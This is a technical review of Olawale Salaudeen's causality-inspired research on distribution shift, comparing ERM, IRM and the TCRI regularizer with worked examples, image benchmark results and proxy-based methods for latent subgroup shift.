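# Olawale Salaudeen's causality-inspired research on distribution shift and domain generalization

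## Why predictors fail in new environments, and which features stay stable

Olawale Salaudeen is a computer scientist who studies distribution shift, the difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a model that reads scans well at the three hospitals that supplied its training data may do much worse at a fourth. His doctoral research uses tools from the study of cause and effect to identify which patterns in the training data should still hold in a new setting, such as the fourth hospital, and to make models rely on those patterns.

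The research led to Salaudeen's computer science dissertation at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Towards externally valid machine learning*, dated July 2024 (Salaudeen, 2024). It aims to build models that don't rely on spurious correlations, which are statistical associations that hold in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. It also looks for conditions under which robustness on a benchmark carries over to the real world. Sanmi Koyejo directed the research and chaired the doctoral committee. Salaudeen did part of the work at the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab, after moving to Stanford in 2022 as a visiting student with Koyejo.

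### Domains, shifts and spurious features

A domain, or environment, is a setting whose data follow their own distribution, such as a hospital, camera site or season. The letter e stands for the domain, X for the inputs and Y for the label the model must predict. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes between domains, while the relation of label to inputs stays the same. For example, one clinic may see older patients than another, but a given set of test results indicates the same chance of disease at both. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when flu becomes more common in winter but its symptoms don't change. Real shifts often change several of these distributions at once.

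Methods for handling a new environment differ in whether they require data from it. Domain adaptation uses some data from the target domain, usually without labels, to adjust the predictor. Domain generalization is harder because no target data are available, so a model trained on several domains has to predict in one that was not part of its training. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) addresses domain generalization.

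The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and minimizes the average error, so a model learns to use any feature that lowers that average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can reduce its training error by treating green as cow and beige as camel, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, this difference suggests that grass is not part of being a cow, but ERM can't use the difference because it pools the photographs.

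Grass is a spurious feature here, written Z_spu. It predicts the label in some domains, but its relation to the label can change or reverse. A domain-general feature, written Z_dg, keeps the same relation to the label in every domain that the assumed causal graph allows. The word "spurious" is imprecise because such a feature can have a real causal link to the label. A cough, for example, is an effect of illness, and it counts as spurious only because the link between the two varies with the season. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski avoid the word for that reason in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020).

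### A worked example with two features

Salaudeen and Koyejo begin their experiments with a simulation small enough to solve by hand. The label is the stable feature plus some noise, and the spurious feature is the label plus some more:

Y = Z_dg + noise with standard deviation 0.25
Z_spu = Y + noise with standard deviation s

There are two training domains, with s = 0.1 in one and s = 0.2 in the other. Take a linear prediction a·Z_dg + b·Z_spu. Substituting the two equations, its error is

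(1 − a − b)·Z_dg + (1 − b)·(noise in Y) − b·(noise in Z_spu).

The first term vanishes when the weights sum to one, so the least-squares weights sum to one. Because they do, the spread of Z_dg, which also differs between the domains in the simulation, has no effect on the weights. The expected squared error is then (1 − b)²·0.0625 + b²·s². Over the pooled data, s² averages 0.025, so the error is smallest at b = 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.025) = 0.71, which leaves a = 0.29. Salaudeen and Koyejo report these weights for ERM.

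So ERM puts most of its weight on the spurious feature, which gives it a lower error on the training data. Its squared error is about 0.01 in one domain and 0.03 in the other, while the stable predictor, which uses Z_dg alone, has an error of 0.0625 in both. If the noise in Z_spu rises to 2 in a new domain, the stable predictor's error stays at 0.0625, but ERM's rises to about 2.05, roughly 33 times as high. The two predictors have equal error at s ≈ 0.34, well under twice the noise of the noisier training domain, and one couldn't tell from the training error that ERM would do worse beyond that point.

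### Causal graphs and invariant prediction

A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct causes as arrows, with no loops. It is useful here because it implies conditional independencies. A and B are independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if learning A gives no further information about B once C is known. This holds in a chain A → C → B, or where C causes both A and B. Where A and B both cause C, knowing C instead makes them dependent. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

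The simulation has the graph Z_dg → Y → Z_spu ← e. Given Z_dg, the label Y is independent of the domain e. But Z_spu is a common effect of the label and the domain, so conditioning on it as well makes them dependent again. The best weight on Z_spu is therefore 0.86 in one training domain and 0.61 in the other.

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction in 2016. They assumed that domains may alter anything in the system except the mechanism by which the direct causes of Y produce it. For each subset of the variables, the procedure fits a regression in each domain and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in all of them. In the simulation, regressing on Z_dg alone gives an error variance of 0.0625 in both domains. Regressing on both features gives about 0.009 in one domain and 0.024 in the other, so the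 procedure rejects that subset.

Arjovsky and colleagues list what stands in the way of wider use. The procedure needs observed variables that mean something causally, which pixels do not, and the original version is linear. Its cost also grows exponentially with the number of variables: 20 candidate features already give about a million subsets. Their alternative, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns the features. Let Φ turn the input into a representation, let w be a predictor on top of it, and let R_e be the average error in domain e. IRM solves

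minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimizes R_e(·∘Φ) in every training domain e.

This differs from ERM in requiring the same w to be the best available predictor in each domain taken alone. Lopez-Paz (2026) notes in *Against All Likelihood* that, with the usual classification loss and no limit on w, this constraint amounts to Y ⊥ e | Φ(X).

Solving one optimization inside another is hard, so in practice people use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to each domain's error, equal to λ times the squared slope of that error with respect to w at w = 1. If the slope is zero in every domain, rescaling the prediction would not reduce the error in any of them.

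### Where IRM falls short

In the simulation, IRM did no better than ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo report weights of 0.28 on Z_dg and 0.71 on Z_spu. IRM's principle is sound in this case, because the only non-zero linear predictor that meets the constraint in both domains is the stable one. The penalty is more likely to be the problem. At the ERM weights, the slope is about −0.015 in one domain and +0.015 in the other, so the squares add up to less than 0.0005, while the stable predictor's training error is 0.089 higher. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower at the ERM weights than at the stable ones unless λ exceeds roughly 190.

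Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this. The squared slope is at most a constant times the training error, so features that make the training error low enough also lower the penalty, whether or not they are stable. The problem gets worse when the training domains are similar or the network has more parameters than it needs.

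IRM would have a separate problem even if it could be solved exactly. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which the stable features relate to a binary label in the same way everywhere, while the averages of d spurious features differ by domain. A weighted combination of the spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint if its best coefficient is the same in all training domains, and each domain adds one linear equation to that requirement. With d weights and at most d domains, a solution generally exists. Using it lowers the training error below that of the best stable predictor, so IRM selects it. Such solutions are ruled out only when the domains outnumber the spurious features. Image data may have many spurious features, and a dataset rarely has more than a handful of domains.

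The result is worse for non-linear data. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the stable one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data but behaves like ERM in any domain moderately far from the training domains. If the spurious correlations reverse in such a domain, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero.

Later work focuses less on the number of domains and more on how much they differ. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a linear model and reach a similar count. Their main condition for recovering the stable features requires at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer domains can be enough if the spurious variation has a simple structure. If the spurious association is identical in every training domain, no amount of data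 will reveal it. They also prove, assuming a related search problem is hard, that in some cases the data contain enough information to find the stable features but no fast algorithm can find them.

Their experiments only partly fit the theory. On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label, IRM's accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 61% to 84% as the colour correlations in the training domains went from identical to very different. ERM's rose from 54% to 76%. IRM therefore led by 7 points even when the correlations were identical, so some of its advantage must come from something other than differences between domains.

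The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, by three causal routes. In most settings, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, and this correlation was reversed in the test data. IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations of text type and causal route, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. On real biographies in which gender correlated with profession, IRM averaged 79% accuracy when that correlation was reversed, against 43% for ERM.

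These conditions favor IRM. The data contain one designed shortcut, the domains differ in exactly the respect that matters, and training updates only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the success to domains that expose the shortcut's instability, and leave fully trained language models to future work. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, concedes that evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM was limited. He blames the difficult optimization and the labels, each of which carries only a few bits of information about which mechanism is right. It seems IRM can work when someone already suspects the shortcut and can arrange the domains around it, which falls short of its original aim.

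### Two hard graphs and one easy one

Salaudeen and Koyejo respond by looking for what a causal graph implies beyond the independence behind IRM. They assume that the observed input X is an invertible mixture of Z_dg and Z_spu, which are not observed separately and which both correlate with the label. They then identify the three graphs that could produce such data.

| Graph | Arrows | Y ⊥ e given Z_dg | Z_dg ⊥ Z_spu given Y and e | ERM enough? |
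|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Z_dg → Y → Z_spu ← e; e may also affect Z_dg | yes | yes | no |
| Anticausal | Z_dg ← Y → Z_spu ← e | yes | yes | no |
| Fully informative | Y ← Z_dg → Z_spu ← e | yes | no | yes |

They illustrate the causal graph with the task of predicting the spread of a disease. Vaccination rates and public health policies are causes of the spread, and coughing is an effect. The domain is the time of year, and how much people cough also changes with the season for reasons unrelated to the spread. The simulation above has the same structure and shows why ERM fails. Z_spu carries information about the label that Z_dg lacks, so ERM uses it, even though the reliability of that information depends on the domain.

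In the anticausal graph, the label causes the features. For example, a medical condition causes symptoms, and the task is to infer the condition from them. Some symptoms follow from the condition in the same way everywhere, while others, such as coughing, also vary with the season. ERM fails as before because each symptom provides separate, noisy evidence of the condition, so a model fit to pooled data will use them all, including the unstable ones. The stability of the useful symptoms needs more justification here because the prediction goes from effect to cause. If the condition is equally common in every domain and produces those symptoms in the same way, Bayes' rule gives the same inference everywhere. Label shift, a change in how common the condition is, would break this stability. Grunenwald and colleagues meet the same requirement in their film-plot task by keeping the genres balanced.

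Hospital readmission illustrates the fully informative graph. Severe illness makes a patient more likely to return and also lengthens the first stay. Length of stay therefore predicts readmission without causing it, and hospitals, the domains in this case, differ in how long they keep patients. But once severity is known, length of stay adds no information about readmission. If one line of the simulation is changed so that Z_spu equals Z_dg plus noise instead of Y plus noise, pooled least squares puts a weight of 1 on Z_dg and 0 on Z_spu, so ERM is already domain-general.

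The guarantee is a little weaker for classifiers. Salaudeen and Koyejo take it from a 2021 analysis by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues, which requires features of bounded size. Within those bounds, a classifier can put a small weight on Z_spu and still get every case right, so minimizing the error rate does not ensure that the weight is zero. Much larger values of Z_spu in a new domain could then change some of the classifier's decisions.

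Salaudeen and Koyejo call the fully informative graph easy and the other two hard. In all three, label and domain are independent given Z_dg, which may explain why so many methods have tried to enforce this independence. In the two hard graphs, Z_dg and Z_spu are also independent given the label within each domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo's regularizer enforces this second property, called target conditioned representation independence (TCRI).

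The classification depends on certain arrows being absent. Salaudeen and Koyejo exclude any arrow between the domain and the label, because the label would then depend on the domain whatever features the model used. Two hospitals that apply different thresholds for the same diagnosis would violate this assumption. They also exclude a direct arrow from the domain to the observed input, as when one hospital's scanner renders the same anatomy differently, unless one assumes a particular form for its effect. An arrow from Z_spu to the label is ruled out more or less by definition, since a feature that affects the label through a stable mechanism would count as domain-general. In the anticausal case, there can be no arrow from the domain to Z_dg, because Z_dg would then be a common effect of the label and the domain.

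Judging whether a real problem meets these conditions takes knowledge of the subject, and the data alone may not be enough to tell. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, for example, that in their model the label could just as well be the cause of the stable features as their effect. Some common shifts clearly fall outside the list. One is a change in the mix of hidden subgroups that affects inputs and labels together, for which Salaudeen and other co-authors developed separate methods.

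## Learning stable features by separating them from spurious ones

TCRI, the independence of stable and spurious features given the label within each domain, would be fairly easy to enforce if the spurious feature had been recorded. If every photograph of a cow or camel were labeled with how much grass it shows, training could penalize a representation that still varies with the grass among cows or among camels. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested penalties of this kind on datasets where the spurious attribute is at least partly known. Salaudeen and Koyejo wanted the same separation without a record of the spurious feature, so their model has to learn both the stable and spurious features and keep them separate.

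The method went through three versions. The workshop paper *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2021) covered only the causal graph. In a simulation, TCRI's average error over the test domains was 1.20 times ERM's, but its error in the worst test domain was 0.11 times ERM's. The preprint *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) added image experiments and a longer theoretical argument, but its loss still included an IRM penalty. The AISTATS 2024 paper dropped this penalty and extended the method to the anticausal graph.

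### The loss

In the 2024 version, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and two linear layers convert the list into two representations, Φ_dg for the stable features and Φ_spu for the spurious ones. A shared predictor θ_c uses only Φ_dg and serves every domain. Each training domain e also has its own predictor θ_e, which uses both representations side by side, written Φ_dg ⊕ Φ_spu. With E training domains, training minimizes

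L = (1/E) Σ_e [ R_e(θ_c∘Φ_dg) + R_e(θ_e∘(Φ_dg ⊕ Φ_spu)) + β·D_e(Φ_dg, Φ_spu) ].

The first term is the shared predictor's error in domain e. The second is the error of that domain's own predictor, included to keep the spurious information in the model. Without it, Φ_spu could be a constant, which is independent of everything, so the penalty D_e would be zero and would not restrict which features Φ_dg uses. Each domain needs its own predictor because a spurious feature may indicate one label in one domain and the opposite label in another. The third term measures how dependent the two representations are among examples with the same label, and β sets its weight.

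For D_e, Salaudeen and Koyejo use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect non-linear dependence as well as correlation. Take the n images in one domain that share a label. Compute how similar each pair is according to Φ_dg, with a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as their features move apart, and put the results in an n × n matrix K. Do the same with Φ_spu to get a matrix L_spu. Then

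HSIC = (1/n²)·tr(K H L_spu H), with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

Here 1 is a column of n ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages. The result is large when pairs of examples that are unusually alike in one representation are also unusually alike in the other, and close to zero when the representations are independent. D_e is the average of this result over the labels. Salaudeen and Koyejo print H with 1/n² where the standard formula has 1/n. This is probably a misprint, since with 1/n², H would subtract almost nothing and the penalty would stay well above zero even for independent features.

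At test time, the model keeps only Φ_dg and θ_c. However, Salaudeen and Koyejo mention that if someone believes a new domain closely resembles one of the training domains, they can use that training domain's predictor and benefit from the spurious information too.

### What independence can identify

Proposition 4.5 in the 2024 paper states when this separation finds the stable features. It assumes that the data come from one of the three graphs, with linear mechanisms and independent noise, and that an invertible function mixes Z_dg and Z_spu into the input. It also assumes that the data have the independencies the graph implies and, by faithfulness, no others. Both representations must correlate with the label, and together they must satisfy what Salaudeen and Koyejo call the total information criterion, which means that a linear map can recover Z_dg and Z_spu from them. Under these conditions,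 Φ_dg equals Z_dg if and only if the two representations are independent given the label in every domain.

One direction has a short proof for the two hard graphs. If Φ_dg is Z_dg, then Φ_spu must provide Z_spu, and Z_dg and Z_spu are independent given the label and domain. This independence fails in the fully informative graph, which the assumptions also include, because Z_dg directly causes Z_spu there.

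The converse matters more in practice, because training can only enforce independence in the hope that this leads to the right features. The proof assumes that independence holds but Φ_dg is not Z_dg, and considers two cases. In the first, Φ_dg has some of the stable features and Φ_spu has the rest. For example, vaccination rates and public health policies both affect the spread of a disease, so they become dependent once the spread is known, like the rain and the sprinkler. Putting them in different representations would violate independence. Salaudeen and Koyejo explain in the preprint that such a split would be harmful because a predictor that has only some of the causes can fail when the others change. In the second case, Φ_dg has some of the spurious features and Φ_spu has the rest. The proof uses faithfulness to conclude that these two parts are also dependent.

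Neither case covers a complete swap, where Φ_dg is Z_spu and Φ_spu is Z_dg. The swapped representations are just as independent, both still correlate with the label, and together they still contain everything, so they satisfy every assumption even though the conclusion is false.

The two-feature simulation from the previous section shows how far independence gets. Let Φ_dg put weights a and b on Z_dg and Z_spu, and let Φ_spu put weights c and d on them. Given the label, the covariance of the two representations is

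a·c·(variance of Z_dg given Y) + b·d·(variance of Z_spu given Y).

The first variance is 0.86 times the second in one training domain and 0.61 times the second in the other. Because these ratios differ, the sum can be zero in both domains only if a·c and b·d are both zero, so each representation has to take exactly one feature. Two domains are enough to separate the features this way, but the zero-sum condition doesn't determine which representation gets which feature.

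In this simulation, the swap has a lower loss than the correct solution for any value of β. The two differ only in the shared predictor's squared error, which is at best 0.0625 using Z_dg alone and about 0.019 using Z_spu alone. Yet Salaudeen and Koyejo report that TCRI learned weights of 1.01 on Z_dg and 0.06 on Z_spu, compared with 0.29 and 0.71 for ERM. If the noise in Z_spu rises to 2, TCRI's weights give an error of about 0.07, compared with roughly 2 for ERM's. Something other than the minimum of the loss must explain why training reached TCRI's weights, perhaps the starting point, and the proposition doesn't cover that.

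The preprint's IRM penalty helps distinguish the stable representation from the spurious one, since a predictor based on a spurious feature usually has a different optimum in each domain. The preprint's main theorem requires this invariance across domains in addition to TCRI. In Remark 5.5, Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that if the spurious representation happens to give an invariant predictor across the training domains, either representation may end up as the stable one. They suggest checking whether the domains' own predictors are interchangeable, but call this "a test, not a fix". Without the IRM penalty, the same ambiguity can arise even when the spurious predictor varies across domains.

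A second gap arises when a problem has several spurious features. Suppose an illness causes both coughing and absence from school, each with its own noise. Coughing and absence are then independent given the illness and the season. Φ_dg could therefore contain the stable features plus coughing, with absence alone in Φ_spu, and the representations would still pass the independence test. Faithfulness doesn't rule this out, because the graph has a single node for all the spurious features and implies nothing about dependence among them. Including coughing would even help the shared predictor. Since images can have many spurious features, this gap seems at least as serious as the swap.

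### The image experiments

Salaudeen and Koyejo test the 2024 method on three image datasets. In each, they hold out one domain, train on the others, and repeat until every domain has served as the test domain.

ColoredMNIST has two labels, one for the digits 0–4 and one for 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies only on the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

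Spurious PACS rearranges PACS, a dataset that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The task in Spurious PACS is to tell "urban" subjects (dog, guitar, house, person) from "non-urban" ones (elephant, giraffe, horse). In one domain the urban subjects are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings. A second domain reverses this, and the third consists of ordinary photographs. A model that learns to classify subjects by painting style in the second domain will do badly in the first.

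Terra Incognita is less artificial, with 24,788 camera-trap pictures from four sites in ten classes, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021). Salaudeen and Koyejo assign it to the fully informative graph, where ERM should be enough.

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-domain accuracy, in percent. GroupDRO trains to improve performance on the worst-off group, and IB-IRM is IRM with an added penalty on the amount of information in the representation. Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain to choose hyperparameters.

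| Method | ColoredMNIST | Spurious PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 / 10.0 | 57.2 / 31.2 | 44.2 / 35.1 |
| IRM | 51.7 / 9.9 | 54.7 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 32.6 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 / 9.9 | 58.5 / 37.7 | 47.8 / 39.9 |
| TCRI | 59.6 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 62.3 | 49.2 / 40.4 |
| IRM, oracle | 68.9 / 62.0 | 67.5 / 53.9 | 42.6 / 30.8 |
| IB-IRM, oracle | 68.4 / 58.5 | 69.0 / 62.3 | 32.8 / 20.4 |
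| TCRI, oracle | 70.4 / 65.7 | 69.5 / 62.3 | 51.2 / 43.0 |

On ColoredMNIST, TCRI's accuracy is 8 points higher than ERM's on average and 35 points higher in the worst domain. ERM scores 10% in that domain, which is what a model would get from colour alone. The second loss term helps, since TCRI without it scored 51.8% on average and 27.7% in the worst domain.

The predictors also behave much as intended when the first domain is held out. The shared predictor scored 68.7%, 69.0% and 68.5% in the three domains, so it can't have relied much on colour. The 80% domain's predictor scored 90.1%, 79.9% and 10.4%, which is almost exactly how often colour matches the label in each domain.

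The separation is much less clean when the third domain is held out. The shared predictor scored 65.6% and 63.4% in its two training domains but 44.1% in the third, worse than chance. This fits the analysis above. Colour agrees with the label in both training domains, so a single colour rule is right 85% of the time on average, and using colour gives the shared predictor a lower loss than using shape. When one of the training domains has the colours reversed, no single colour rule works in both, and using shape gives the lower loss. TCRI did far better in the third domain than a pure colour rule would, but it had not removed colour from Φ_dg.

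### How the models were chosen

Every method in the comparison has hyperparameters, and the choice among the trained models can matter as much as the choice of method. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the field had no common protocol for training and evaluation before the DomainBed test suite. Salaudeen and Koyejo follow DomainBed's search scheme and try 25 hyperparameter settings on ColoredMNIST, but only five on each of the other datasets.

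The usual rule selects the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. This favours spurious features for the same reason that ERM does. For example, if the training domains are the first two of ColoredMNIST, a colour model scores 85% and the ideal shape model 75%, so the rule selects the colour model. In the hard cases, Salaudeen and Koyejo therefore select the TCRI model whose two representations depend least on each other, as measured on held-out data from the training domains. The baselines have no second representation, so their models are still selected by accuracy.

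That is defensible as a comparison of complete procedures, since a real user wouldn't have labels from the new domain either. But it doesn't show that TCRI's loss learns better features than IRM's. With oracle selection, which isolates the effect of the loss, TCRI's lead over IRM on ColoredMNIST shrinks to 1.5 points on average and 3.7 in the worst domain, and IRM's worst-domain figure has an error bar of 4.9 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from the selection rule. The independence score is also far from ideal as a selection rule, since TCRI's worst-domain accuracy was 65.7% with oracle selection and 45.1% without it.

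Terra Incognita does not have this problem. Salaudeen and Koyejo treat it as an easy case, so they use training-domain accuracy to select models for every method. TCRI has the best results, but it leads GroupDRO by only half a point in the worst domain, where TCRI's error bar is 1.6. Under oracle selection, ERM has the best average, 52.9% against TCRI's 51.2%, while TCRI is one point ahead in the worst domain. That is roughly what one would expect if ERM is sufficient here.

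It is also somewhat surprising that TCRI does no harm, since stable and spurious features are not independent given the label in this graph. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma argue that no single independence constraint can work well across all shifts. Salaudeen and Koyejo's reply is only empirical and depends on having assigned the dataset to the right graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) instead selects the graph from the data. On the original PACS, which has no known true graph, its method selected one structure when photographs or cartoons were held out and another when paintings or sketches were held out.

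### Spurious PACS and the majority class

TCRI's most impressive result is its 62.3% worst-domain accuracy on Spurious PACS, where no baseline reaches 38% under the usual selection rule. But because the classes are unequal in size, a model can do fairly well by always giving the same answer. If each domain uses all the available images, the class counts are those of the standard PACS release, shown below. These counts are consistent with the totals of 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings and 2,344 cartoons reported in *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024).

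| Test domain | Urban | Non-urban | Always "urban" | ERM | TCRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | 1,217 | 741 | 62.2% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | 1,307 | 1,127 | 53.7% | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| Photographs | 1,087 | 583 | 65.1% | 97.6% | 65.0% |

In two of the three domains, TCRI's accuracy is within a point of what always answering "urban" would score. In the third, it is almost nine points higher, which giving the same answer every time can't explain if the domain has these counts. Always answering "urban" would average 60.3%, higher than any baseline but 3 points lower than TCRI.

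The models may have given the same answer for every image in the middle domain too. Under oracle selection, IB-IRM scored the same 62.8% and 62.3% in the first two domains, with error bars of 0.3 points or less. Two different algorithms would agree this closely if both gave one answer for every image and the actual mix of images differed from the published description. The accuracies alone can't show whether this happened, but a count of each model's "urban" and "non-urban" predictions would.

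Selecting for independence makes such a collapse more likely, because a representation that carries no information is independent of any other. The proposition excludes this case by requiring both representations to correlate with the label. Salaudeen and Koyejo suggest checking whether the predictors do better than chance, and the shared predictor doesn't appear to do so on photographs.

The 2024 loss may not have produced these numbers. The 2022 preprint reports the same three accuracies, with the same error bars, for a version of TCRI that penalizes conditional covariance instead of HSIC. The 2024 paper lists them under HSIC. The preprint's HSIC version scored 35.1%, 52.5% and 68.5%, a lower average than ERM's. On a similar two-class task in the preprint, built from another photo collection, VLCS, the covariance version beat ERM in the worst domain, 49.6% to 37.9%, but trailed it on average,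 51.9% to 55.9%.

Salaudeen and Koyejo warn in the preprint that TCRI is "very conservative" and discards information that might have been useful in the domains where a model is used. They recommend it where stability is critical and the new domains may differ substantially from the old ones. That trade is generally reasonable, but it doesn't explain the fall from ERM's 97.6% to TCRI's 65.0% on photographs. The two training domains pair styles and subjects in opposite ways, so ERM could gain little from style. It must have learned something about the subjects themselves, which transferred to photographs almost perfectly. A method that had found the stable features should have done about as well. With oracle selection TCRI reached 82.4% on photographs, so its loss can produce a much better model than the one its independence score selected.

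## Adapting when the mix of hidden subgroups changes

IRM and TCRI both look for features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere, but sometimes no such features exist. Suppose one hospital serves many more low-income patients than another, and income affects both patients' symptoms and how their illnesses develop. If nobody recorded income, the relation between any symptom and the illness may differ between the hospitals, even though it is the same for patients with the same income.

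In a latent subgroup shift, an unobserved variable U, the subgroup, affects both the inputs X and the label Y. The subgroup proportions differ between the source domain, which has labels, and the target domain, which has none, but every distribution within a subgroup stays the same. Salaudeen worked with co-authors on two domain adaptation methods for this problem. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at AISTATS 2023, lists its ten authors alphabetically. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) has eight authors, with Salaudeen third.

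### An example with two subgroups

Let X be a symptom that half the patients in each subgroup have, and let Y be an illness. Subgroup 2 makes up 10% of patients in the source and 90% in the target.

| | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Illness rate with the symptom | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Illness rate without it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
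| Symptom rate among the ill | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Symptom rate among the healthy | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The share of patients with the symptom is the only rate in the table that is the same in source and target, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. A covariate shift correction reweights the source patients until their symptoms match the target's. Here they already match, so the prediction for patients with the symptom stays at 0.26.

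Label shift methods usually estimate the target's illness rate from its unlabelled inputs. Here those inputs look the same as the source's, so the estimate stays at 19% although the true rate has risen to 51%. Even with the true rate, a label shift correction would give a probability of illness of 0.61 with the symptom and 0.38 without it, when the correct values are 0.74 and 0.28.

### Recovering the subgroups

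Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two extra kinds of variable. A proxy W is a noisy indicator of the hidden subgroup U, as a patient's region is of income. A concept C is a high-level description that carries the whole direct effect of the inputs X on the label Y. If X is a raw health record with temperatures and blood cultures, C might be a physician's summary of whether there is an infection and how far it has spread. In the causal graph, U has arrows to X, W, C and Y, and the only other arrows form the chain X → C → Y. So W gives no further information about the other variables once U is known, and X gives none about Y once both U and C are known.

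The source data must contain X, C, W and Y, but the target data need only X. Write p for distributions in the source and q for those in the target. If U were observed in the source, Bayes' rule would give the target predictor directly, because nothing changes within a subgroup:

q(Y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(Y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u)/p(u).

In the example, the ratios q(u)/p(u) are 1/9 and 9, and the formula gives the correct 0.74. These ratios are the only part that depends on the target, and the unlabelled inputs can supply them through one equation for each value of x:

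q(x)/p(x) = Σ_u p(u | x) · q(u)/p(u).

The method needs as many independent equations as there are subgroups. The example fails this rank condition because the symptom is equally common in both subgroups, which makes the two equations identical. The target's mix of subgroups therefore can't be estimated from its symptoms. The method can work only if the inputs depend on the subgroup.

To do without observing U, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues adapt a 2014 result by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl. Fix one concept value c and one label y. Let the matrix A record how often each pair of x and w occurs given c, and let B record how often each pair occurs together with y, with totals added to both. Within a subgroup, X, W and Y are independent given c, so the matrices factor as

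A = RᵀMS and B = RᵀMΛS, which gives A⁻¹B = S⁻¹ΛS.

R contains the distribution of X in each subgroup given c, and S the distribution of W. M and Λ are diagonal, with entries p(u | c) and p(y | c, u). Since A and B come from observed data, one can compute the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B, which are the label probabilities p(y | c, u). The eigenvectors give the proxy's distribution in each subgroup. Solving linear equations then yields p(u | x) and p(Y | x, u).

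This requires X and W to have at least as many values as there are subgroups, the matrices to have enough rank, and the label probabilities to differ between subgroups. Every subgroup in the target must also occur in the source. The calculation doesn't identify which subgroup is which, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula sums over all subgroups.

For continuous data, the matrices become functions, which become impractical to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. The main practical estimator is therefore an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Here the code is one of ten categories that stand for subgroups. The encoder takes all four variables as input, but a separate decoder reconstructs each variable from only its direct causes in the graph. The trained encoder then assigns a category to every source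 example, and ordinary classifiers learn p(u | x) and p(Y | x, u).

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with two subgroups and 10,000 examples per dataset. The table shows results in the target when one subgroup grows from 10% to 90%. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
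|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 0.686 | 79.7% |
| Covariate shift weighting | 0.327 | 92.0% |
| Label shift weighting, true label proportions | 0.685 | 82.9% |
| Autoencoder without the graph's structure | 0.673 | 79.4% |
| Autoencoder with the graph's structure | 0.813 | 89.2% |
| Adjustment formula with U observed in the source | 0.917 | 93.2% |
| ERM on labelled target data | 0.919 | 93.4% |

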